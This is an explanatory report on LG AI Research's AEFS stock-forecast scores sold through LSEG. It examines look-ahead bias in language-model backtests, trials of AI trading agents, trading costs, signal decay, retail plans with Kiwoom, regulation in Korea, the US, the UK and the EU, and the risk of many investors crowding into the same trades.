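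The AI gave separate scores for several forecast periods, and the one-month score is the closest match to AEFS. A portfolio based on it had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, compared with more than 2.4 for the one-day score. The one-month portfolio still had a positive alpha, but its record covered only 137 trading days, fewer than seven separate four-week periods.

Chance also affected the scores themselves. Chen and Pu questioned the model about 350 times on each of 30 stocks and compared the average answers with the single answers they used in their main test. The correlation was 0.63, so a single answer was a fairly rough guide to the model's average answer. Customers therefore can't assume that an overnight change in a language model's score reflects something that happened at the company.

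### How a model can already know the answer

Most studies of language models use backtests, and these have a problem that older forecasting models did not. A model trained on text from 2024 may already know which stocks rose in 2022. An example in Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, shows how this can happen:

1. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announces a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its shares rise about 318 percent the next day.
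2. News outlets write about the jump for months.
3. Meta trains its language model Llama 3.3 on text up to December 2023, which almost certainly includes both the announcement and the later articles.
4. A researcher gives the model the original headline and asks whether the news is good for Kodak's shares.
5. The model answers "good", and the backtest counts a correct forecast.

The model may have inferred that a large loan would help Kodak, or it may have reproduced the stock's jump from its training data. The backtest can't show which happened, but only the inference would help forecast how stocks will respond to tomorrow's news.

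Gao and colleagues tested Llama's memory by removing the headline. They gave it only Kodak's name, stock symbol and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. Llama put a probability of about 99.99 percent on "up". They repeated the test for more than 91,000 headlines from 2012 to 2023. In about 23 percent of cases, Llama put at least 95 percent of the probability on a direction instead of answering "unknown". It never did so in 7,806 attempts for 2024, after its training text ended.

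This memory affected its forecasts. When Llama rated a headline good instead of neutral, the stock's return the next day was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. When its recall was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) stronger, the effect grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. This extra effect disappeared in 2024. In a second test, Llama read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and forecast their investment spending. Stronger recall made less difference in this test, about 12 percent, perhaps because fewer people write about investment budgets than about share prices.

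Some researchers try to keep a model from recalling later events by hiding company names and dates. That removes the most obvious clues, but a model can still identify Kodak from a story about a famous maker of camera film that will now produce drug ingredients. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, cited by Gao and colleagues, found that neither hiding details nor telling a model to ignore later events reliably prevented recall. Hiding details can also remove information needed to make a forecast without relying on memory.

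*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) defends ordinary backtests. In that study, ChatGPT sorted news into good and bad to forecast the whole US market, and an investor who followed the forecasts would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 instead of 0.30. The paper argues that look-ahead bias is not a serious concern because ChatGPT learned language in general, and nobody adjusted it using future market returns. The Kodak test weakens this argument because Llama, also a general-purpose model, learned about the jump from its training text.

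### Models that have never read the future

A more reliable solution is to train a model only on older text. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve small language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and had them rate 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral. Each headline went to a model whose training text ended before the year the headline appeared. The researchers then bought stocks with good news and sold short those with bad news, holding each position for one day.

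*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar series of models going back to 1999. To check for leaks, the researchers asked the models to fill in the winners of US presidential elections. No model could name a first-term president elected after its training text ended. They then used the models to forecast next-day returns from financial news between 2008 and 2023.

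| Study | Sharpe ratio with only earlier text | Sharpe ratio with later text |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| He and colleagues | 4.80 | 4.90 |

In the first study, using the 2024 model for every headline raised the Sharpe ratio by 14 percent. The second study used a version of Llama more than 50 times as large for comparison, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The methods may explain why the results differ. Yan and colleagues asked their models directly whether the news was good, which makes it easy for a remembered outcome to affect the answer. The study by He and colleagues used language models only to turn headlines into numbers, and a separate model learned how those numbers related to past returns.

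Both studies found that most of the predictive power remained when the models had no information about the future, so look-ahead bias can't explain all the good results. But both studies tested only next-day forecasts. The bias could be larger over four weeks, because a model may recall more easily that Nvidia rose through most of 2023 than how it moved on a particular day.

If the language model in LG's tests for 2020 to 2024 was trained on text written in 2024, that text could have included the outcome of almost any forecast in the tests. The effect on the results would depend on how much the final score relied on that model.

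### Longer tests of AI trading agents

Li and colleagues criticise short tests, including one of the system TradingAgents that covered only three stocks over three months. They built a testing framework, FINSABER, to see how two other systems, FinMem and FinAgent, would do over two decades. These AI agents read news and filings and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock.

The researchers first repeated FinMem's original test, which ran from October 2022 to April 2023. The original reported gain on Tesla was 61.8 percent. In the repeat, FinMem gained 5.3 percent with one language model and 19.9 percent with another. Both results were much better than holding Tesla shares, which lost 20.5 percent. On Netflix, however, both versions of FinMem did worse than holding the shares.

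They then tested the agents from 2004 to 2024 on stocks drawn from historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market. With randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding returned 6.7 percent a year after broker commissions, compared with 4.5 percent for FinAgent and −0.1 percent for FinMem. FinAgent earned more than buying and holding when it traded stocks with strong momentum (14.0 percent a year against 9.9 percent), but its Sharpe ratio was much lower. The researchers could not distinguish either agent's alpha from luck.

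The agents were too cautious when the market was rising and took too much risk when it was falling. They performed poorly even though their language models' training data may have included some of the outcomes, which should have helped them.

This is good evidence against trusting a six-month backtest on a few famous stocks, but weaker evidence against AEFS. Both agents used versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have far surpassed. They also considered one stock at a time and decided when to trade it, whereas AEFS lets an investor compare thousands of stocks and choose among them.

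### Small stocks and trading costs

AEFS covers many companies that few analysts follow, and it would make sense for their prices to be easier to predict. The evidence is mixed. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the best overall network had an R² of 0.70 percent for the 1,000 largest stocks and 0.45 percent for the 1,000 smallest. Yet the portfolios did better when small companies had more weight:

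| Portfolio of highest minus lowest forecasts | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Equal amounts in each stock | 2.45 |
| Equal amounts, without the smallest stocks | 1.69 |
| More money in larger companies | 1.35 |

These results can both be true because R² measures the share of a stock's movement that a model predicts, and small stocks move more. Suppose a large stock typically moves 8 percent a month and a small one 20 percent. With the R² figures above, the typical forecast would be 0.7 percentage points for the large stock (√0.0070 × 8) and 1.3 points for the small one (√0.0045 × 20). The small stock offers more profit before trading costs, but if buying and selling it costs 2 percent, compared with 0.05 percent for the large stock, only the large stock is worth trading on a typical forecast.

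Trading costs matter more when trading is frequent. In the live test by Chen and Pu, about 57 percent of the 20 stocks changed each day. The gap between buying and selling prices was at most about 0.02 percent, so replacing those stocks cost roughly 0.01 percent of the portfolio a day, far below even the lower alpha of 0.184 percent. With the same turnover, a gap of 0.32 percent would have canceled out that alpha, and many small stocks have wider gaps.

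The high Sharpe ratios in the news studies also depend on daily trading. The portfolio that He and colleagues built with the time-limited model earned 61 percent a year before costs, or about 0.24 percent per trading day. If all its stocks changed every day, trading costs of 0.12 percent on the stocks it bought and 0.12 percent on those it sold short would have cancelled the return.

AEFS has an advantage on trading costs because its forecasts cover four weeks. A customer who replaces a portfolio monthly pays these costs 12 times a year, instead of about 250 times with daily trading. But news may lose much of its value within days, as the weaker one-month results in the live test suggest.

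### What happens when many investors use a signal

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how quickly signals fade by following 97 characteristics that earlier studies had found could predict returns. Portfolios based on these characteristics earned 26 percent less after the original data ended, and 58 percent less after the research was published.

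By McLean and Pontiff's estimates, a signal that earned 10 percent a year in the original study would have earned 7.4 percent in new data and 4.2 percent after publication. The first decline happened before most investors could have read the research, so it gives an upper limit on how much of the original return was due to luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the second decline, equal to 32 percent of the original return, to investors who learned of the signal and traded on it.

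Fortune (2012), reporting on an early draft with fewer signals, wrote that the decline was particularly severe in large stocks that are easy to trade. The final paper also found higher returns in volatile stocks that are hard to trade, so signals seem to last longest in stocks with the highest trading costs.

The AEFS scores may lose their advantage more slowly than an academic signal because outsiders can't easily reproduce them and LG can update its models when old patterns stop working. But the advantage could also fade faster, because AEFS customers all receive the same finished scores at the same time, while investors who read an academic paper have to build the strategy themselves. If the advantage fell by 58 percent, the roughly four percentage points a year in LG's test for 2020 to 2024 would shrink to about 1.7, before subtracting any costs the test left out.

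The amount of money following the scores matters more than the number of customers. Suppose 50 funds each spread $10 million evenly across the same 20 stocks, putting a total of $25 million into each stock. For the median company in the Russell 1000, which trades about $365 million a day, $25 million is 7 percent of a day's trading. For a tiny company that trades $500,000 a day, it is 50 days' trading, so the four-week forecast would expire long before the funds had finished buying.

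Customers would also compete with each other at the market's opening. If a stock was going to rise 3 percent and their orders pushed the opening price up by 1 percent, they would earn only about 2 percent. If the stock's score then fell, many of them might sell at the same time, a risk that concerns regulators. Crowding can even make a signal look better for a time, because new customers' buying raises the price of stocks that earlier customers already own.

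### Why a weak signal can still be valuable

A forecast that is right only slightly more than half the time can be useful if an investor can use it many times. For example, someone might bet $1 on heads at each toss of a coin that lands on heads 51 percent of the time. After 100 tosses, the expected profit is $2, but luck typically moves the result by $10, so the chance of a loss is nearly 40 percent. After 10,000 tosses, the expected profit is $200 and luck typically moves the result by only $100, so the chance of a loss is about 2 percent.

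Thousands of stocks offer something similar, which is why an R² of 0.40 percent could support a profitable portfolio. Even for a single investment, a small R² can be useful. Gu and colleagues use this formula for the Sharpe ratio of an investor who adjusts a holding according to a forecast:

new ratio = √((old ratio² + R²) ÷ (1 − R²))

Their best forecast of the S&P 500 had a monthly R² of 1.8 percent, meaning it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the index's monthly returns. Using the forecast could still raise an investor's yearly Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, by more than a third, from 0.51 to about 0.70. The index's yearly ratio of 0.51 is about 0.147 a month, and the forecast would raise the monthly ratio to √((0.0216 + 0.018) ÷ 0.982) = 0.20, or about 0.70 a year.

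However, stocks tend to move together, so their returns are not independent. If the roughly 6,200 stocks in an average month of the study had been fully independent, an R² of 0.40 percent could have produced a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 17 (√(0.004 × 6,200 × 12)). The equal-weighted portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45.

Spreading money over more stocks also doesn't reduce the average cost of a trade. If a forecast earns 0.2 percent per trade and each trade costs 0.3 percent, making 10,000 trades instead of 100 makes a loss more certain.

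Trading costs matter much less to a fund that was going to trade anyway. A manager who has already decided to buy stock in one of two similar companies can choose the one with the higher score at no extra trading cost. A fund can also combine AEFS with other signals whose errors differ, and trade only when the combined forecast is strong enough to cover the cost. Used in these ways, a score could be worth paying for even if a portfolio that bought the 20 highest-scoring stocks every month failed to beat the market.

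## Who uses the scores, and what rules apply?

LSEG sells the scores to professional investors, but neither it nor LG appears to have named one that pays for them. LG has also signed agreements that could take its forecasts to Korean private investors and to Korea's national pension fund. The main AI laws in Korea and the European Union (EU) do not list stock forecasting as a high-risk use, so the older rules on investment advice matter most.

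### Institutional customers

LSEG recommends the scores to quantitative researchers, risk managers, market strategists and fund companies. It gives no price in its fact sheet and asks interested firms to contact the sales team. Neither company has published revenue from the product.

The closest thing to a named client is Canada's national pension fund, which ZDNet Korea mentioned in September 2026 when it reported that LG AI Research had signed contracts with several global investors. ZDNet Korea didn't say what the contracts were for. LG AI Research also forecasts lithium prices and product demand, so any contract with the fund may be unrelated to AEFS.

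Outsiders can't tell whether the scores are worth buying without knowing the price. A fund that used them to manage $20 million and gained an extra 1 percent a year would earn an extra $200,000. It would come out well ahead if an annual subscription cost $50,000, but would lose money at $250,000 even though the forecasts were good. A fund ten times larger with the same percentage gain would profit at either price, as long as its own orders didn't move stock prices too much.

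LSEG also prohibits anyone from redistributing its content without written consent, so a broker needs a separate agreement to show the scores to its clients.

### What LSEG gains

Investors have worried that AI will hurt companies that sell financial data. If a chatbot can collect and analyse a company's accounts and news from the web, a fund might cancel an expensive subscription. LSEG's chief executive, David Schwimmer, rejected this view in February 2026, as Basar (2026) reported in *LSEG is ‘More Valuable in an AI World’*. He argued that heavily regulated customers won't rely on material from the public internet, and said that 98 percent of the group's revenue does not come from public data.

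In a live test by Chen and Pu, an AI model found market-beating stocks by searching the web, which gives some reason to doubt the need for licensed data. But a bank that has to show a regulator where a number came from may still prefer a licensed source.

AEFS gives LSEG a finished forecast to sell alongside the raw data. It also fits LSEG's current business. The group has connected its data to AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and by February more than 60 financial institutions were using those connections. LSEG is moving from charging per human user to charging by data consumption or per company. Schwimmer expects that if AI agents replace human traders, each agent will in effect be a licensed customer. An agent can easily read a daily file of 5,000 scores.

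LSEG earns more with every subscription it sells, but each customer would prefer that few others have the scores, because a signal tends to weaken as more investors trade on it.

### Are the scores available to private investors?

LG AI Research, LSEG and Kiwoom Securities signed their agreement in Seoul on 13 April 2026. They plan to show scores and simple explanations on Kiwoom's trading platform, develop asset management services and market the results together, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First “Explainable AI Investing” Service Commercialized in Korea*.

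Kiwoom has a large market for forecasts of American stocks. Korean investors held about $8.4 billion of US shares at the end of 2019 and $200.2 billion in early October 2026, as 이 (2026) reported in *씽크풀, AI로 美 증시 움직임 한눈에…증권사 MTS 공급 본격화*. The scores come out at 4:30 a.m. in New York, which is early evening in Seoul, so a private investor there could read a new score after work and place an order before the US market opened.

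It is unclear whether the service is live. The headlines in April used the words "commercialized" and "roll out", but the articles beneath them described a plan. Later reports differ:

| Date | Report | State of the Kiwoom service |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Asia Business Daily | Agreement signed, service planned |
| By mid-June 2026 | Digital Today | LG and Kiwoom still building it |
| September 2026 | 박 | EXAONE BI in use in Kiwoom's services |

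Digital Today took its description from Korea's science ministry. The September report, *LG AI연구원, 국민연금 1400조 굴릴 'AI 투자비서' 개발* (박, 2026), was about a different agreement and mentioned Kiwoom only in passing. Its wording could refer to a public service, a trial or a tool for Kiwoom's own staff. Kiwoom does not appear to have announced a launch, so the service is best described as agreed on but not confirmed to be open to the public.

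Kiwoom has released other AI tools that are easy to confuse with LG's forecast. On 2 October it added an AI search function to its app (김, 2026, *키움증권, 대화형 통합 'AI 검색' 출시*). Its investment chatbot runs on technology from another Korean company, Thinkpool (손, 2026, *키움·토스證 AI 투자정보 확대 경쟁…정확도 지수 신뢰할만할까*). A Kiwoom customer who asks the chatbot about Nvidia may therefore not be getting LG's forecast.

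Private investors may also struggle to interpret the quality figures such services publish. Toss Securities, a rival of Kiwoom, reported an accuracy of 0.756 for its AI. 손 points out that this figure measures how well the system judges whether a piece of evidence is relevant to a price move, not how often its finished explanations are right. Toss also reported a precision of 0.548 on the same task, so about 45 percent of the items the system accepted as evidence were unsuitable. If Kiwoom shows LG's scores, the most useful number to put beside a score of 92 would be the hit rate for scores above 80, which was 57 percent in LG's own test.

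### Korean stocks and the national pension fund

LG's agreement with KOSCOM covers the Korean market. KOSCOM supplies trading data, company disclosures and Korean economic indicators, and LG has adapted its forecasting system to use them. The two companies plan to sell the result through KOSCOM's customers in Korea and LSEG's sales network abroad.

김 says the Korean service launched on 7 July 2026, the day the companies signed the agreement. On that day, however, 황 described the service as something the companies intended to build. LG may have had a working system ready when it signed, or 김 may have treated the signing as the launch. Lee Dong-hyun, a manager at KOSCOM, said in September that the analysis would have to consider Korean corporate governance, industry regulation, disclosures and local news. The Korean version will therefore need its own tests, since good results for US stocks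 wouldn't show that the Korean scores work.

The pension agreement is less closely related to AEFS. On 11 September 2026, LG AI Research and the National Pension Service, which manages about 1,400 trillion won, signed a memorandum of understanding to develop AI for running the fund. Their first project is to analyse and forecast exchange rates. EXAONE BI will combine economic indicators, news and research with the pension service's own data. The two organisations will first check whether the idea works.

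Exchange rates matter to a Korean fund because it pays pensions in won. If it buys $100 million of US stocks when a dollar costs 1,400 won, it spends 140 billion won. If the stocks then gain 5 percent but the dollar falls to 1,330 won, the investment is worth $105 million, or 139.65 billion won. The fund has a small loss in won even though the stocks rose in dollars.

A successful project would be good publicity for LG's forecasting, but it would provide little evidence about the stock scores. The National Pension Service has not announced that it buys AEFS or uses it to choose shares.

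### Who makes the investment decision?

LG AI Research writes that AEFS "operates entirely without human intervention". In July 2026 the newspaper Edaily (이데일리) interviewed Lee Hwa-young of LG AI Research. According to the headline, *AI 애널리스트 4명이 매일 8000개 기업 분석…투자 판단은 사람이* (2026), people make the investment decision.

The two statements are compatible because AI produces the score and a person decides whether to trade on it. Lee had made the same distinction in November 2025, describing the output in The Korea Times as insights "for humans to interpret when making decisions".

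LSEG suggests that quantitative researchers put the score into systematic models, which choose trades by fixed rules. If a fund's software reads the file at 4:30 a.m. and sends its orders at 9:30, a person designed the rules but nobody decided to buy that particular stock. LG has said how it intends customers to use the scores, but it has no obvious way to make them comply.

A private investor still makes the decision, but has much less to check the score against. A research desk can compare it with its own models, while someone using a phone may see only the number and a confidently worded paragraph. Jo described the planned Kiwoom service as explaining "not only what to buy, but why", which sounds much more like a recommendation than information for a person to interpret.

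### When is a score investment advice?

In all three countries, the answer depends on what the seller does with the score as well as on the score itself. Suppose Palantir scores 92. The same number could reach an investor in several ways:

- A fund receives it in a file with 5,000 others.
- A broker shows it to everyone who opens the Palantir page in its app.
- The broker sends a customer a message saying that Palantir would suit their portfolio.
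- The broker's software buys Palantir for the customer.

Providing the file is the closest to supplying data. Sending the personal message counts as investment advice almost anywhere, and making the automatic purchase counts as portfolio management. The broker's public page is the hardest to classify.

Korea's Financial Investment Services and Capital Markets Act requires firms to register if they advise clients on the value of investments or on whether to buy them. It exempts advice that is given to the general public and not tailored to anyone. Publishers who charge for such advice must still report their business to the regulator, and since August 2024 they have been barred from advising paying members through two-way channels such as chat rooms.

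Kiwoom already has a securities licence, so its main concern is the Financial Consumer Protection Act. Under the Act, a broker that recommends an investment to an ordinary customer has to check that the investment is suitable and explain it properly. These duties would probably apply to a message based on a customer's own holdings, while a score that every user sees is closer to published research.

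The partners plan to offer AI wealth management as well as scores, according to UPI's *LG joins with London Stock Exchange Group to develop AI services* (2026). Automated services that advise individuals or manage their money face stricter rules in Korea, including a test of the software before it goes on sale. KOSCOM, LG's partner for the Korean scores, has run that testing programme since 2016.

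In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to anyone who regularly issues analyses or reports on securities for payment. Read literally, the Act covers a company that sells stock scores. But it exempts genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exemption to investment newsletters because they did not tailor their advice to individual readers.

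AEFS has the same feature, since every customer gets the same scores on the same schedule. It is less clear that a data file for institutions counts as a publication in general circulation. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for comments on whether index providers and similar data companies act as investment advisers, but the request did not settle the question.

A US broker that recommends a stock to a private customer must act in that customer's best interest. Showing all customers another company's rating does not normally count as a recommendation. Fidelity, for example, has long shown its customers a stock rating from LSEG's StarMine. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, has said its existing rules on supervision and customer communications also apply when a firm uses generative AI. The SEC proposed extra rules for brokers and advisers that use predictive software,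 but withdrew them in June 2025.

In the **United Kingdom**, the law covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. For most authorised firms, only a personal recommendation counts, meaning one presented as suitable for the customer or based on their circumstances. The test for unauthorised firms is wider and can include opinions sent to many people at once. A score of 92 for Palantir concerns a particular investment and implies an opinion on its merits, so LSEG's position depends partly on which of its companies sells the product, and the fact sheet doesn't name that company.

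### Who answers for a loss?

A wrong forecast is rarely enough to make anyone liable. Even the highest scores are often wrong, so it is common to lose money on a stock that scored 92. To recover the loss, an investor would usually have to show that someone broke a legal duty.

Suppose a Kiwoom customer buys a stock with a score of 92 and loses 30 percent. If Kiwoom only displayed the score and described it fairly, the customer would probably bear the loss. The customer would have a much better case against Kiwoom if it had presented the score as a 92 percent chance of a gain, or told the customer, a cautious retiree, that the stock was suitable. The case would not be against LG or LSEG, because the customer has no contract with them. LSEG also states that it is not liable for errors in its content or for "any actions taken in reliance on such content". Such disclaimers have limits, and English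 law, for instance, can require those in a company's standard terms to be reasonable.

A fund manager who uses AEFS remains responsible to the fund's investors. Responsibility within the firm may be less clear. The consultancy Samil PwC (삼일PwC경영연구원) found in *AI가 바꾸는 자산운용업 거버넌스* (2026) that Korean asset managers had adopted AI one department at a time, and that some still lacked company-wide controls and clear lines of responsibility. If the research team buys the scores, the trading team loads them and the compliance team files the Commentary, each may assume that another has tested the scores.

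International guidance makes the firm that uses the AI responsible for that testing. On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together regulators from the major economies, completed a set of recommended practices for AI in finance. According to 손, the practices distinguish between recording and reproducing an AI system's results and explaining how the system reached them. Firms can make up for a limited explanation with extra testing and human oversight. An AEFS customer can easily meet the recording standard by keeping the daily files. The Commentary may not meet the explanation standard, since nobody has shown that it gives the real reasons for a score.

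### What the AI laws require

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. Stock forecasting is not listed. Unlike a loan decision, which determines what happens to a particular person, a stock score is an opinion about a company that an investor can ignore. The government can add areas by decree, so stock forecasting could be included later.

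The Act's rules on generative AI are more relevant. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and label the output as AI-generated. A language model writes the Commentary, so LG and Kiwoom would need to make that clear to Kiwoom's customers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

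The EU's AI Act leads to a similar result. Its list of high-risk uses in finance includes judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance, but not forecasting share prices. The Act also requires publishers to disclose when AI wrote a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A private data file probably falls outside this rule. If a European broker published the Commentary to everyone, it would not qualify for the exemption unless it added a human reviewer, because LG's process is fully automatic.

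Neither law requires proof that the forecasts are accurate. A badly performing stock score with the right label could comply with both.

Financial regulators have also issued guidance. Korea's Financial Services Commission revised its AI guideline for the financial industry in June 2026, emphasizing reliable data and models and consumers' interests. The European Securities and Markets Authority has named poor data, opaque decisions and overreliance on AI as risks to investors.

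### What if everyone follows the same model?

Regulators also worry about many investors acting on similar AI forecasts. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and behave alike in a crisis. If many funds sell the same stocks at once, the falling prices can cause funds that have borrowed money or set limits on their losses to sell more.

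The committee had evidence that the conditions for this were developing, but not that it had happened. A 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 percent of UK financial firms used AI and that outside suppliers provided about a third of the uses. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all those named. These figures cover all uses of AI, including fraud detection and customer service, so they don't show how many firms trade on the same forecasts.

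Other evidence suggests that the problem was still small. The European Securities and Markets Authority reported in 2025 that only a tiny share of EU funds advertised that they used AI to choose investments. In October that year, the FSB found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data. Regulators might therefore miss crowding until it had caused trouble.

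An experiment at the US Federal Reserve gave a more reassuring result. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee had language models repeat a classic trading experiment in which each participant has some private information and can see what others have done. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and copied other traders less. But the researchers could still lead them to follow the crowd by instructing them to maximise profit.

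That experiment tests a different danger from the one AEFS creates. The traders in it each had their own information, whereas AEFS customers all receive the same score, so they can end up in the same trade without copying anyone. Customers who combine the score with their own research will make more varied trades than those who just buy the top 20 stocks.

A retail service could bring in far more people at once. The simple mode of Kiwoom's app, which is popular with beginners, has had more than 1.7 million users, according to 이 (2026), in *170만명이 선택한 키움증권 MTS…비결은 'AI 투자도우미'*. If Kiwoom showed them a score of 95 for a nano-cap and 1 percent of them each bought $500 of its shares, their orders would total $8.5 million. For a company whose shares trade $500,000 a day, that is 17 days' normal trading, and the orders could arrive in a single evening. The price would jump, the forecast would appear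 correct, and the last buyers would have paid far more than the price LG's system had used to produce the score. Kiwoom could reduce this risk by leaving the smallest companies out of the service.
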